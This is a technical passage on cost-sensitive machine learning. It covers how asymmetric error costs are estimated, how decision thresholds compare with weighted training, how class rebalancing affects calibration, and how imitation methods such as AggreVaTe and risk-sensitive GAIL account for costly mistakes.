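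The proposed explanation is that the Federal Reserve under Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, feared inflation above its target more than inflation below it. A central bank with this fear sets interest rates a little higher than it otherwise would, so inflation is below the target on average. If the staff's forecast equals the target, the forecast is then too high on average.

Another possible explanation is that the staff were slow to learn how the economy was changing. Capistrán Carmona objects that learning would have made the bias fade, whereas it lasted almost twenty years, and that gradual learning cannot explain why it changed sign so suddenly. The staff may also have misjudged how far unemployment could fall before inflation rose, guessing too low a rate in the 1960s and 1970s and too high a rate in the 1990s. An objection to this explanation is that they could have corrected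 the bias by looking at their own past errors, but that assumes they made good use of those errors, which is part of what the study set out to test.

Politics could also explain some of the bias. Gandrud and Grafström (2015), in *Inflated Expectations*, found that the staff's forecasts from the 1970s to 2007 were on average about 11% too low under Republican presidents and 13% too high under Democratic ones. They attribute this to a mistaken rule of thumb that Democratic governments bring higher inflation. Party cannot fully explain the bias, since Republicans held the presidency from 1981 to 1993 and the forecasts in Capistrán Carmona's data were too high for most of that time. But if the rule of thumb had any influence, some of the bias that the method converts into a cost ratio was a mistake.

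Around 1982, many private forecasters also went from under-predicting inflation to over-predicting it. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*, could not explain the switch by unequal costs alone. They needed both a constant tendency to over-predict, unrelated to costs, and a cost-driven tendency to under-predict that grew with the variance of inflation. When inflation became steadier, the tendency to under-predict weakened and the constant tendency outweighed it.

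Suppose a forecaster always adds half a percentage point to the forecast and, because of unequal costs, subtracts a quarter of the variance. With a variance of 4, the forecasts are half a point too low on average, and with a variance of 1, they are a quarter of a point too high. An analyst who estimated a separate ratio for each period would conclude that the forecaster's costs had reversed, although only the variance had changed. This explanation fits the Federal Reserve less well, because its bias changed sign in about 1979 and inflation became steadier only after 1982.

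Zellner's warning about reading intent into past errors applies here too, because the method finds a ratio for almost any bias. It would produce a cost ratio even for a faulty thermometer that usually reads half a degree too high. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) makes the reverse point about older tests, which assume equal costs and so are poor at distinguishing an irrational forecaster from one with unequal costs.

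The test with additional information helps, but it can miss irrational forecasts when the sample is small. Capistrán Carmona simulated forecasts that misused information and had a true ratio of 4 to 1. With 100 observations, the test could not detect misuse that pushed the forecasts upward, but with 500 it could. The Federal Reserve sample has 76 quarters, so Capistrán Carmona tries to compensate by using several kinds of information. The test did not reject rationality with any of them.

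The recovered cost ratio also depends on the loss that the analyst assumes, so it is meaningful only together with that loss. For normally distributed errors, a bias that implies a ratio of 4 to 1 under asymmetric squared loss implies 2.4 to 1 under pinball loss.

For imitation, the cautious bias matters as much as its cause, because a model trained to copy the Federal Reserve's forecasts would also learn to over-predict inflation. Training the model with a four-to-one loss would add a second cautious bias wherever its copy was inexact, so the developer would count the same caution twice.

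### Deriving a ratio from consequences

A developer who knows the consequences of each error can calculate the cost ratio directly. Suppose an unnecessary engine overhaul costs $200,000, while skipping a necessary one carries a 5% risk of a $40 million failure. The expected cost of a miss is then $2 million, ten times the cost of a false alarm. These figures are invented, but an airline could estimate the real prices and probabilities.

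This approach has a problem when it matters how a bad outcome came about. Many doctors accept a duty to "do no harm", which can mean that injuring a patient who would have recovered anyway is worse than failing to cure one who needed treatment. The cost of an error then depends on what would have happened under the other choice, which nobody observes.

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) sets out the problem for a decision with two options, such as whether to treat a patient, and an outcome that is either good or bad. Each patient belongs to one of four groups: those who recover either way, only with treatment, only without it, or not at all. A doctor sees each patient either treated or untreated, so no one can tell from the data who belongs to which group or, without further assumptions, how large the groups are.

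Suppose that in a very large trial 60% of untreated patients recover and 70% of treated patients do. Many combinations of the four groups fit these results. The table gives the two extremes for 100 patients.

| Group | If treatment harms nobody | If treatment harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 60 | 30 |
| Recover only with treatment | 10 | 40 |
| Recover only without treatment | 0 | 30 |
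| Recover neither way | 30 | 0 |

If a harm and a cure count equally, the difference between the columns doesn't matter. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 10 in both cases, from 10 cures and no harms or from 40 cures and 30 harms. But if each harm counts twice as much as a cure, the net benefit is 10 in the first case and 40 minus 60, or −20, in the second. More generally, if a harm counts $k$ times as much as a cure and treatment harms $h$ patients in 100, the net benefit is

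$$10-(k-1)h.$$

The unknown $h$ drops out only when $k=1$. A larger trial would measure the 60% and the 70% more precisely, but $h$ could still be anything from 0 to 30.

If $k$ is below 4/3, treatment is beneficial even when $h$ is 30, so the decision doesn't depend on the exact value of $h$. Above 4/3, it depends on how the decision-maker handles the uncertainty. Someone who wants the best worst-case result would stop treating at $k=4/3$, while someone who wants to limit regret, the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight, would continue up to $k=5/3$. At $k=1.5$, for example, treating everyone could turn out 5 units worse than treating nobody, while treating nobody could forgo 10 units of benefit.

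If doctors can assume, based on the biology, that the treatment never prevents a recovery, then $h$ is zero and $k$ is irrelevant. In driving, a simulator can show both outcomes by replaying the same scene with and without a swerve, although the answer is only as reliable as the simulator.

Whether $k$ should exceed 1 is an ethical question. A doctor is more directly responsible for an injury than for an illness that ran its course, and patients may avoid doctors who they fear will hurt them. But withholding the treatment in this example means 10 fewer recoveries per 100 patients, whichever column is true. People who judge a policy only by how many patients recover will want $k=1$, which also avoids the problem of identifying $h$.

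### Using a range instead of a number

Because all three routes are uncertain, a developer will often know the ratio only within a range. The simplest response is to compute the best decision at each end of the range and compare the two.

In the earlier example with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, suppose the pinball ratio lies somewhere between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. The expected costs, with over-prediction at 1 per unit, are:

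| Forecast | If the true ratio is 4 to 1 | If the true ratio is 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 19.9 | 39.9 |
| 108.4 (best for 4 to 1) | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| 110.7 (best for 6 to 1) | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| 112.8 (best for 9 to 1) | 15.2 | 17.5 |

Choosing the wrong end of the range raises the expected cost by 8–12%, while choosing 6 to 1 raises it by less than 3% whichever end is right. Ignoring the asymmetry raises it by 42% or 127%, depending on which end is right. A rough ratio gives most of the benefit in this example, so a developer doesn't need to delay training to find a precise one.

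A rough ratio can be riskier when the prediction jumps between two values, as it does on the dry-or-wet road, from 40 to 60 metres at a pinball ratio of 4. If the plausible range is 5 to 50, both ends give 60 metres and the uncertainty is harmless. If the range is 2 to 10, the low end gives 40 metres and the high end gives 60. Predicting 60 when the true ratio is 2 adds 8 units to the lowest achievable expected cost, while predicting 40 when the true ratio is 10 adds 24. Predicting 60 limits the possible loss, but narrowing the range first may be worth the effort because the wrong choice adds substantially to the expected cost at either end.

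## Putting the costs in training or in the decision

Once the cost ratio is set, a developer can either weight the training loss by it or train on an ordinary symmetric loss and apply the ratio to the finished model's probabilities. The second approach is called ex post weighting. If training worked perfectly, both would lead to the same decisions. In practice they can differ, and for large, flexible models ex post weighting has usually done at least as well.

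### The decision threshold

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which chest X-rays a radiologist should check for pneumonia, and the model gives one X-ray a probability $p$ of showing it. Flagging the X-ray has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}}$, where $c_{\text{FA}}$ is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{FA}}+c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

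If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the hospital should flag an X-ray even when it is 98% likely to be clear. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which later work usually cites for this rule, points out more generally that it can be best to act as if one answer is true even when another is more probable.

In the formula, $c_{\text{FA}}$ is the extra cost of acting on a harmless case rather than leaving it alone, and $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the extra cost of leaving a harmful case alone rather than acting on it. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure the two from different baselines. The engine example in the previous section made this mistake. It compared a $200,000 unnecessary overhaul with a $2 million miss, a ratio of 10 to 1, which would put the threshold at 9.1%. But a necessary overhaul also costs $200,000, so a miss costs only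 $1.8 million more than a correct alarm. The correct ratio is 9 to 1, which puts the threshold at 10%.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a genuine one. The bank should therefore refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above 34%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. It can use one unweighted model for both decisions and revise its cost and benefit figures without retraining.

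The rule relies on accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that a fixed cost threshold guarantees nothing about error rates if the classifier is overconfident or otherwise poorly calibrated. With a threshold of 1%, the calibration has to hold near 1%, where harmful cases are scarce. The hospital would need roughly 10,000 X-rays rated at about 1% to confirm, to within 0.2 percentage points, that such X-rays show pneumonia 1% of the time.

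A developer without that much data can instead search for the cut-off with the lowest total cost on held-out cases. This only requires the model to rank cases well. Elkan recommends it for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but usually gives probabilities that are too extreme. The Python library scikit-learn includes a tool for this search.

### What weighting does to a stated probability

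The other design multiplies the loss on every harmful case by a weight $w$, equal to the cost ratio. If a case has true probability $q$ of being harmful and the model gives it $p$, the expected cross-entropy becomes

$$-wq\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

The slope is zero when $wq/p=(1-q)/(1-p)$, so the best prediction is

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

In other words, the weight multiplies the odds by $w$. At 99 to 1 the effect is large:

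| True probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

Weighting harmful training examples 99 times as heavily as harmless ones turns a true 1% probability of harm into a stated 50%. A system that acts whenever the stated probability exceeds one half therefore makes the same decisions as an unweighted model with a 1% threshold. Elkan derived the weights for this purpose, since standard learning algorithms had a built-in cut-off of one half. Keeping only one in 99 of the harmless examples has the same effect on the best prediction, but it throws away data.

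A doctor who sees "84%" will think pneumonia is likely, when the true probability is 5%. The costs can also be counted twice. If the hospital applies its 1% threshold to the weighted scores, it flags every X-ray with a true probability above about 0.01%, as though a miss were 9,801 times as costly as a false alarm. Distillation also counts the costs twice if the teacher was trained with the weights and the developer weights the student's loss again.

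Solving the formula for $q$ gives the inverse,

$$q=\frac{p}{p+w(1-p)},$$

which turns 84% back into 5%. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia with weights of 1, 9 and 99 to 1, and averaged the predictions of several networks at each weight. Only the unweighted scores matched the observed frequencies. The weighted scores were too high by about the amount the formula predicts, and the inverse brought them back into line.

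The inverse works only if training has reached the best weighted prediction. Caplin and colleagues call this condition loss calibration. It holds if the model could not lower its weighted loss by replacing every occurrence of one score with another. An overconfident network doesn't meet the condition, and its recovered probabilities will be overconfident too. With 99-to-1 weights, storing scores as whole percentages also loses most of the information about high-risk cases, because a stated 99% corresponds to a true 50% and a stated 99.9% to a true 91%.

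With more than two classes, it may be impossible to recover the class probabilities from the predictions of a model trained with costs. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen when the cost matrix has no inverse. For example, if each answer has the same cost for bacterial pneumonia as for viral pneumonia, the best prediction depends only on their combined probability, and no formula can recover the two separate probabilities from it.

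Where the inverse fails, a developer can fit a curve that maps scores to observed outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. Unlike the inverse, both methods need labelled data that the model has not seen.

### A direct comparison of the two designs

Autor and colleagues compared the designs on two image tasks. In the first, they trained networks on 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single disease label or none, and gave one condition at a time a weight of 99 to 1. They also tried weighting every label by its rarity. In the second, they adapted a vision transformer, a type of image network, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. They put the weight on the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

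Each comparison had five runs with the weighted loss and five with the ordinary loss. The researchers converted the ordinary probabilities with the weighting formula and judged both designs on weighted loss, which weighted training tries to minimize. The table gives the averages. Classification utility counts correct answers, with extra credit for the emphasized class, so higher is better.

| Emphasized class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, ex post | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post |
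|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All labels, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in every application. Its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training in every application except infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. The gains in utility were smaller, at 6% for pneumonia and zero for two of the other conditions, because a better probability often leaves the final answer unchanged. A hospital that uses only the final answer would gain little from switching to ex post weighting in some of these tasks.

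Leaving out the costs altogether was worse than either design. In the pneumonia task, the ordinary, unadjusted predictions had a clearly higher weighted loss than those from weighted training.

These results are limited because Autor and colleagues took each run's best score on the test images, which inflates the scores of both designs, and tried only one single-class ratio, 99 to 1. They also cite earlier work by three of the authors that found a statistically significant but small effect on a yes-or-no version of the pneumonia task, and they infer that the problem grows with the number of classes. Many safety decisions are yes-or-no, so the small effect may be the more relevant one.

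### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result in terms of incentives. A loss function determines both what a model should output given what it has learned, which they call choosing, and how much the loss falls when the model learns to distinguish cases better. Weighting gives the right incentive to choose but a weaker incentive to learn over most of the range of risks. With a weighting of 99 to 1, the best output is 96% for a patient with a 20% risk and 99.7% for a patient with an 80% risk, so telling them apart changes the output very little.

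Suppose two equally common groups of patients have risks of 20% and 80%. A model that cannot distinguish them assigns everyone a 50% risk. Learning the difference lowers the ordinary cross-entropy by 28%, but the weighted version by only 15%. Training follows the slope of the loss, so a smaller reduction gives a weaker push toward learning the distinction. Scaling up all the weights doesn't help, because engineers would normally lower the learning rate to compensate.

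At low probabilities, the comparison reverses. If the two groups have risks of 0.2% and 1.8%, distinguishing them lowers the ordinary loss by 7% and the weighted loss by 15%. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities and might therefore be the better design where initial learning is very easy.

A hospital with a 1% threshold needs a model that can distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 1.8% risk, because that difference determines who gets checked. It gains nothing from distinguishing 20% from 80%, since it flags both patients. Weighted training places relatively more emphasis on the distinction near the threshold, but it still did worse in the experiments, presumably because large networks can learn both distinctions.

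Sampling noise may explain part of the result. Pneumonia accounts for 0.3% of the training X-rays, or about 190 images, and at 99 to 1 those images carry 23% of the total weight, so what the network learns depends heavily on a few pictures. Autor and colleagues reject a classical version of this explanation because it predicts that ordinary training would win even without the adjustment, and it didn't. That objection seems too quick, because unadjusted probabilities are fitted to a different target and would score badly on weighted loss even if the network had learned more. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, but both count against heavy weights on rare classes.

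### Rebalancing rare outcomes

Developers often weight or resample their data because harmful cases are rare, without any cost ratio in mind, but the mathematical effect is the same as choosing one. If 4% of patients have a disease and the developer balances the classes one to one, the odds of disease are multiplied by 24, and a cut-off of one half corresponds to a true risk of 4%. The developer has in effect set the cost of a missed case at 24 times that of a false alarm, whatever the real costs are.

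In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested class balancing on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on three versions balanced by oversampling (duplicating rare cases), undersampling (discarding common ones) and SMOTE (creating artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones).

Balancing barely changed how well the models ranked patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. This area fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the change for undersampling was not statistically significant. Calibration worsened more. The Brier score, where lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the participants had, oversampling raised one model's Brier score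 from 0.027 to 0.162, whereas predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored about 0.038.

Much of this damage is the distortion that the weighting formula predicts. In the coronary artery disease data, 11% of patients had the disease, so balancing should multiply the odds by 8, which adds 2.08 to the log-odds. The three balanced models overstated the log-odds by 2.08, 2.12 and 2.05. A developer could undo such a shift with the inverse formula.

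But flexible models don't always follow the formula. On the oversampled diabetes data, AutoGluon, a tool that combines many models automatically, overstated the log-odds by 1.36, while the formula predicts 3.18. Applying the formula's inverse would therefore have overcorrected the average risk. AutoGluon's predictions were also too extreme, and the inverse would not have corrected that.

In one clinical task, balancing did improve the ranking by one measure. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, which occurred in 1.85% of 3.7 million readings. Undersampling raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to 0.91, and Andersen and colleagues suggest that it stopped the common cases from dominating the trees. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking that focuses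 on the rare cases, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Zewen Liu, 2026) is more favorable to SMOTE. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, for two kinds of tree ensemble on five public datasets.

| Training | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
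| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |

SMOTE improved the ranking but made calibration slightly worse. Adding Platt scaling made calibration better than it was before SMOTE, but the gain in ranking disappeared, partly because the scaling used up some of the training data. The study does not report Platt scaling on the original data, so the low calibration error of 0.021 may be due to the scaling alone. Undersampling did the most harm. On a dataset with 70 harmless cases for every rare one, it left about 50 training examples and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395.

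The inverse formula did not fix the calibration of the SMOTE models. With gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, the formula raised the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.026. Zewen Liu attributes the failure to SMOTE's artificial cases, which change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

Zewen Liu recommends class weights because they barely affected calibration. For someone who wants a cautious model, that is a warning sign. Weights are meant to inflate the predicted probabilities, so they should disturb calibration if they work. On the 70-to-1 dataset, the formula implies a large upward shift, but the calibration error rose only from 0.008 to 0.009, so the weights apparently did almost nothing. For random forests, a likely reason is that the trees keep splitting until each final group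 of training cases belongs to one class, and weights can't change the proportions in a group with only one class.

### Weights that fade during training

Cost weights can lose their effect in deep networks in a similar way. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a network early in training but matter less and less once it separates the training examples perfectly. When every training example has almost zero loss, multiplying some of the losses by 99 changes little. A perfect copy needs no cost weights for the same reason, but this network fits only the training data perfectly and still makes errors on new cases.

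Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weights' effect with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. They considered this unsatisfactory because developers have no way to know how much regularization produces a given cost ratio. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights corrected imbalance in traditional models but made no visible difference to deep networks on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. L2 regularization didn't restore the effect in that setting.

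These findings are compatible with the X-ray results. In the pneumonia task, both designs reached their best scores within the first ten of forty passes through the data, while the weights still had an influence. A developer who trains for longer may end up with a model whose outputs show no cautious bias, even though its code includes the weights.

### When training-time weights help

Cost weights can help when a model is too small to learn every useful distinction, such as when 10,000 patients fall into three groups but the model can only divide them into two.

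| Group | Patients | With pneumonia | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% |
| Middle | 1,500 | 45 | 3% |
| High | 500 | 300 | 60% |

Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the model separates the high-risk group from everyone else. The other two groups have a combined risk of 0.5%, so a 1% threshold flags only the high-risk patients. This produces 49 misses and 200 false alarms. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the total cost is equal to 5,051 false alarms. The weighted loss is lowest when the model separates the low-risk group instead. The system then flags the middle and high groups, with 4 misses, 1,655 false alarms and a total cost of 2,051. No later adjustment can turn the first model into the second, because the first gives low-risk and middle-risk patients the same score.

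Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, prove a more general result about regret, the excess cost of a decision over the best possible one. They compare two methods. One fits a model by maximum likelihood and then chooses the best decision under it, while the other fits the model directly to minimize the cost of the resulting decisions. The direct method tends to have lower regret when the available models are far enough from the truth, but maximum likelihood is less likely to produce very large regret when one of them is nearly right. One reason for the second finding, according to Mo Liu's tutorial, is that converting predictions into decisions filters out much of the information in the data.

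Small distilled students are therefore more likely to benefit from weights, as the aircraft-advisory network described earlier did from its asymmetric loss.

Whether cost weighting helps depends on more than capacity. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) weighted training examples by how clear-cut they were, on the view that misjudging an obvious case is worse than misjudging a borderline one. These costs vary by example rather than by direction of error, but the training method is the same. Cost-weighted error fell by 15% on images of injured turkeys, rose by 7% on photographs of wild and cultivated plants, and hardly changed on toxic comments or blood-pressure data. It fell by 20% on synthetic data, where the inputs almost completely determined the costs.

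Kang and Mussmann suggest that cost weights help when a model can predict the costs from its inputs. Their results on plant photographs fit this idea. The weights made results worse when they trained only a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, but helped when they trained the whole network, which could learn features related to the costs. If only capacity mattered, we would expect the opposite. They also tried a decision threshold based on the costs, and its results were just as uneven.

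Some systems have no later step at which to apply a threshold. A steering controller outputs an angle, and training it with a quantile loss can build a safety margin into that angle. Hardware that can't be changed may report only the more probable label, and weighted training can then move its cut-off. A developer who controls the software doesn't need weighting just to avoid showing users a probability they might misread, because the software can apply the threshold internally and show only the decision. Weighting also fixes one cost ratio for everyone, which is a disadvantage if users face different costs.

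### A decision procedure

1. Train on the ordinary loss, with harmful and harmless cases in their natural proportions. Set aside a test set and a separate validation set with the same proportions.
2. Compute the threshold from the costs and check calibration near it on the validation set, recalibrating if necessary. If there are too few cases to check, pick the cut-off with the lowest total cost on that set. Any budget for extra labels should go mainly to cases near the threshold, where, as Mo Liu's tutorial explains, new data are most likely to improve decisions.
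3. If the model is small, or the finished system can't apply a threshold, train a second version with cost weights. Compare the total cost of misses and false alarms on the test set, giving each version its own best cut-off where the system allows one. Keep the weighted version only if its advantage is larger than the variation between training runs.
4. Record the weight alongside any weighted model. Convert its scores back to probabilities, and check them, before showing them to a person, applying a cost threshold or using them as labels for a student.

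## Weighting a copied action by its consequences

A wrong turn of the steering wheel changes every situation that follows, unlike a wrong answer about one X-ray, which has no effect on the next. Training a policy to copy a driver therefore takes more than assigning a weight to each kind of error, because the harm of an action depends on whether anyone can still recover from it.

Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a car that learns to drive near the edge of a cliff. Their example concerns DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Behaviour cloning learns only from situations the expert encountered. DAgger lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the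 training data and trains again. The learner sees how to correct its own mistakes, but DAgger still counts every disagreement with the expert equally.

Suppose two policies each disagree with the expert on 2% of decisions. The first errs only on open road, where a mistake costs 1. The second makes half its mistakes at the edge, where a mistake costs 1,000. Their expected costs per decision are

$$0.02\times 1=0.02\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\times 1+0.01\times 1{,}000=10.01.$$

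DAgger does not favor the first policy, although the second costs 500 times as much. It would even rank the second above a third policy that errs on 4% of decisions, all on open road, and costs only 0.04. A rough cost estimate would be enough to correct this. If a mistake at the edge were assigned a cost of 50, the second policy would still rank last, at 0.51.

Counting disagreements can also favor a policy that crashes. Once the car has left the cliff, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is easy to copy. On a trip of 100 decisions, a policy that drives off the cliff at the tenth but otherwise agrees with the expert has a disagreement rate of 1%, while a policy that gets home safely with two small errors has a rate of 2%.

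### Recording what happens next

Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe, replaces the count of disagreements with the cost-to-go, the total cost from a given action until the end of the task. It works in rounds:

1. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment. In the first round, the expert can do this part.
2. The car tries out some action, which may be a bad one.
3. The expert takes over and drives to the end, and the system records the cost from the trial action onward.
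4. After many such drives, the developer adds the new records to all the earlier ones and trains a cost-sensitive classifier, a policy that picks the action with the lowest expected cost-to-go.
5. The new policy drives in the next round. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best on validation drives.

The recorded cost is small if the trial action moves the car slightly toward the edge, because the expert steers back, and large if the action makes a fall inevitable. The learner learns which mistakes matter without anyone specifying a cost ratio for each situation, although someone must still assign a cost to the fall.

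A simple way to do step 4 is to train a model with ordinary squared error to predict each action's cost-to-go, then choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. As with ex post weighting, the training loss itself is symmetric.

With enough rounds and unlimited data, the method guarantees that

$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T\,\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected cost of a whole trip and $T$ the number of decisions. The term $\varepsilon$ is the average avoidable cost per decision of the best policy the learner could represent, measured in the situations that arose during training. If a trip has 100 decisions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the learner's trips cost at most 5 more than the expert's. The guarantee also requires a "no-regret" training procedure, one that over many rounds does almost as well as the best single policy in hindsight.

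The guarantee is weak when the expert is much more skilled than any policy the learner can represent. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer one is safe. Suppose the short road costs the expert 10 and the long one 20. The learner could take the long road for 25, but on the short one it would fall once in five trips, at a cost of 1,000 each time. Because the expert drives after the trial action at the junction, the recorded costs are 10 for the short road and 20 for the long one, so the learner takes the short road. The guarantee is weak here because $\varepsilon$ is large.

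Ross and Bagnell also describe the reverse arrangement, in which the expert drives first and the learner finishes the trip. The records would then include the learner's own falls, but the learner would practise mainly where the expert goes, and this expert never takes the long road.

AggreVaTe's main practical drawback is how much expert effort it requires. A drive of 100 decisions gives DAgger 100 labels but AggreVaTe only one record, so collecting 10,000 records could take 10,000 drives. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting with plain imitation and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. If the road runs near a real cliff, the trial actions also have to be run in a simulator.

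### Matching the expert's costs

Often a sensor records costs, but nobody knows what level is acceptable. For example, an electric delivery van may log its battery temperature without a stated limit. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) takes the limit from the expert's demonstrations. It trains the learner to imitate the expert as closely as possible while keeping its average cost no higher than the expert's.

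They build on generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the learner's actions from the expert's, and trains the learner to fool it. Shao and colleagues add a cost term, so the learner minimizes

$$\text{imitation loss}+\lambda\,(\text{learner's average cost}-\text{expert's average cost}).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight given to one unit of cost, measured in units of imitation loss. It rises during training while the learner's cost exceeds the expert's and falls when the learner's cost is lower. The developer doesn't have to choose the weight in advance, which avoids one of the difficulties of setting a cost ratio. A variant called MALM holds back part of each batch of data to adjust $\lambda$.

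The table compares GAIL and MALM on five of the study's 12 simulated tasks. Return is a percentage of the expert's, and excess cost is how much an episode's cost exceeds the expert's.

| Task | GAIL return | GAIL excess cost | MALM return | MALM excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 95% | 392 | 81% | 0 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 96% | 242 | 86% | 0 |
| Humanoid | 123% | 74 | 96% | 3 |
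| PointGoal (reaching a goal past hazards) | 95% | 7 | 95% | 0 |
| CarButton (pressing the right buttons) | 61% | 18 | 52% | 13 |

GAIL exceeded the expert's cost on all 12 tasks, while MALM exceeded it on six, usually by very little. Caution did not reduce the return on PointGoal, but it reduced the return by a seventh on HalfCheetah, where every movement above a set force counted as a violation. The HalfCheetah expert had about 547 violations per episode, so a copy can have just as many without exceeding the expert's cost.

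### Matching the expert's worst runs

An average can hide disasters. One violation on every trip and 100 violations on one trip in 100 give the same average cost. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, therefore put the condition on the worst runs. Their measure is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR: the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of runs, such as the worst 30%. The learner solves

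$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[C^\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha[C^\pi]\le\text{CVaR}_\alpha[C^{\text{expert}}],$$

where $C^\pi$ is the cost of a run under policy $\pi$.

Closely imitating an expert's average behavior provably does not guarantee similar results in the worst runs. If the learner's overall pattern of situations and actions is within a distance $\delta$ of the expert's, their CVaR (the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs) can still differ by $\delta/\alpha$. That is 3.3 times the distance for the worst 30% of runs and 100 times for the worst 1%, because a difference confined to 1% of runs barely affects the overall pattern.

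The method doesn't need records of how harmful each run was because it uses the discriminator's score instead. Training therefore treats the runs that look least like the expert's as the worst and focuses most on them, but they aren't always the most harmful.

One test was CartPole, in which the policy balances a pole on a cart, with random variation added to the force. Higher scores in the table are better. The first two columns average the last 100 policies of each training run, and the last column averages the ten of those policies with the best tail scores.

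| | Mean | Worst 30% of runs | Worst 30%, ten best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 296 | 109 | 258 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | 319 | 208 | 278 |
| Expert | 333 | 294 | 294 |

GAIL reached 89% of the expert's mean score but only 37% of its tail score, and the risk-sensitive objective raised the tail figure to 71%. As the last column shows, selecting GAIL's best policies improved the tail more than changing the objective did, but this comparison favors the selected policies because the same runs were used to choose and score them. Selection also requires access to the true costs. On a second task, swinging up a pendulum, the tail cost fell only from 1,495 to 1,419, while the expert's was 401.

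The method needs more demonstrations than plain GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues used 100, while the original GAIL experiments used between one and 20. Only one run in 100 falls in the worst 1%, so little of the data bears on the tail, as with extreme quantiles.

### Collecting demonstrations near danger

A careful expert seldom comes close to an obstacle, so the recordings contain few examples of escaping from one. SAFE-GIL changes the recordings and leaves the loss alone. While the expert steers, the system adds a disturbance that pushes the robot toward danger:

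$$\text{applied action}=\text{expert's action}+d(x).$$

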